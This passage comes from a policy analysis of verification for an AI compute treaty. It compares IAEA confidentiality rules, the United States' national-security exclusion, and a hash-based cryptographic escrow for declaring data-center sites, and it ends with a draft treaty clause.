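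The IAEA has long handled information of this kind. Its model safeguards agreement restricts data to staff who need it for their work, and allows the agency to publish summaries only if the states concerned agree. The Additional Protocol adds rules on handling secrets, staff employment terms and leaks. A state can also keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises, where inspectors may read them but not take copies. An AI treaty could handle substation and generator details the same way. This would be somewhat less convenient for inspectors, who could not analyze those details by computer alongside the trade data.

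#### The American exclusion

The United States wanted more protection than this. The national security exclusion in its version of the Protocol also covers locations and information associated with the excluded activities. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, said the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exception". But in a 2002 letter, the American ambassador to the IAEA called its use a "unilateral prerogative" that nobody could challenge or review, and said the United States would make "full and repeated use" of it. Hirsch reports both statements.

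The government also decides when and where managed access applies, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). Under the BIS rules, inspectors can visit a place missing from the American declaration only if the government agrees. The Senate also required the president to certify, before the United States adds a location to its declaration, that doing so will not harm national security. Congress then has 60 days to block the addition.

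In an AI treaty, these terms would let the United States leave a 60 MW connection at a military base off its list and refuse to discuss it. China would surely demand the same right. Each country could then build its largest undeclared data center on a base without breaking the declaration rule.

### Committing to a list without showing it

A state could instead include its sensitive sites but hide their entries until someone has a reason to see them. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a way to do this for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites before going further, and North Korea did not want to hand over what could become a list of bombing targets.

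The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string. But nobody can in practice work backwards from the string to the text, or find two texts that give the same string. Applied to electrical connections, the escrow would work as follows:

1. The state lays a grid over its map. With points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, a little over a mile, North Korea has 151,200 of them. A rectangle around China would have about 8 million.
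2. It writes an entry for every point, which either describes the site there or records that there is none. It adds a secret random number to each entry, so that outsiders cannot guess the text and test their guess. It also adds a random number from the treaty body, to prove that it did not prepare the entry earlier.
3. It hashes each entry, then combines the results in pairs and hashes those, and continues until a single string remains.
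4. It gives the treaty body this final string, which could fit on a slip of paper. If the state later changed even one entry, the string would no longer match.
5. When the treaty body asks about a point, the state shows that entry and one extra hash from each level of pairing, 18 in North Korea's case or about 24 in China's. The treaty body repeats the calculation. If it gets the original string, the entry is genuine, and every other entry stays hidden.

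A state can also divide an entry into layers, revealing a site's use and capacity first and its generators only before a visit. Each side can choose a hash function it trusts, and the state can combine them to guard against a flaw in any one function.

In the foundry case, the escrow would stop the state from claiming that its original entry was "zinc works". This would help against governments that revise their story under pressure, as Syria did 20 times. The state could still correct an entry, but everyone would know about the correction.

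But putting every entry in escrow would remove most of the benefit of the treaty's cross-checks. The treaty body caught the foundry by comparing its stated use with the meter readings. Without access to stated uses, analysts could not make that comparison. They could not narrow 1,000 sites to 100, and would have to go back to opening entries at random, with a 10% chance of success.

Newer proposals reduce the problem a little. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using a public random number generator to choose which missile silos a state must show to satellites. The same method could choose entries from a numbered list, so that neither side controlled the selection. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to let a state show that it is within a treaty's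 limits without revealing data about its warheads.

A similar proof could confirm how many sites an escrow contains and how much power they may draw in total. That would stop a state from writing a vague entry for every point on the map so that any site that inspectors found would seem to have been declared.

The best compromise is probably to keep the escrow for military sites and let the treaty body read everything else. Added to the illustrative clause, the rule might read:

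> 11. The treaty body shall show entries only to staff who need them and publish only national totals. A Party may place entries for military sites in a cryptographic escrow if it proves their number and combined capacity in each region. Each year the Party shall open a random sample of these entries. It shall also open the entry for any place the treaty body names, and admit inspectors if that entry shows no site.

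No escrow can reveal a site that the state left off the list. The state would write "no site" for that location, and the final string would look as valid as any other. The treaty body would learn of the omission only if it already suspected the place and asked about it. Philippe and colleagues propose sending inspectors in that case, and they argue that the risk of being caught this way gives a state good reason to list everything from the start. That risk is real for a 100 MW data center that satellites can see, but for a 5 MW cluster in an ordinary building, it depends on someone noticing the power use, the chips or the people who work there.
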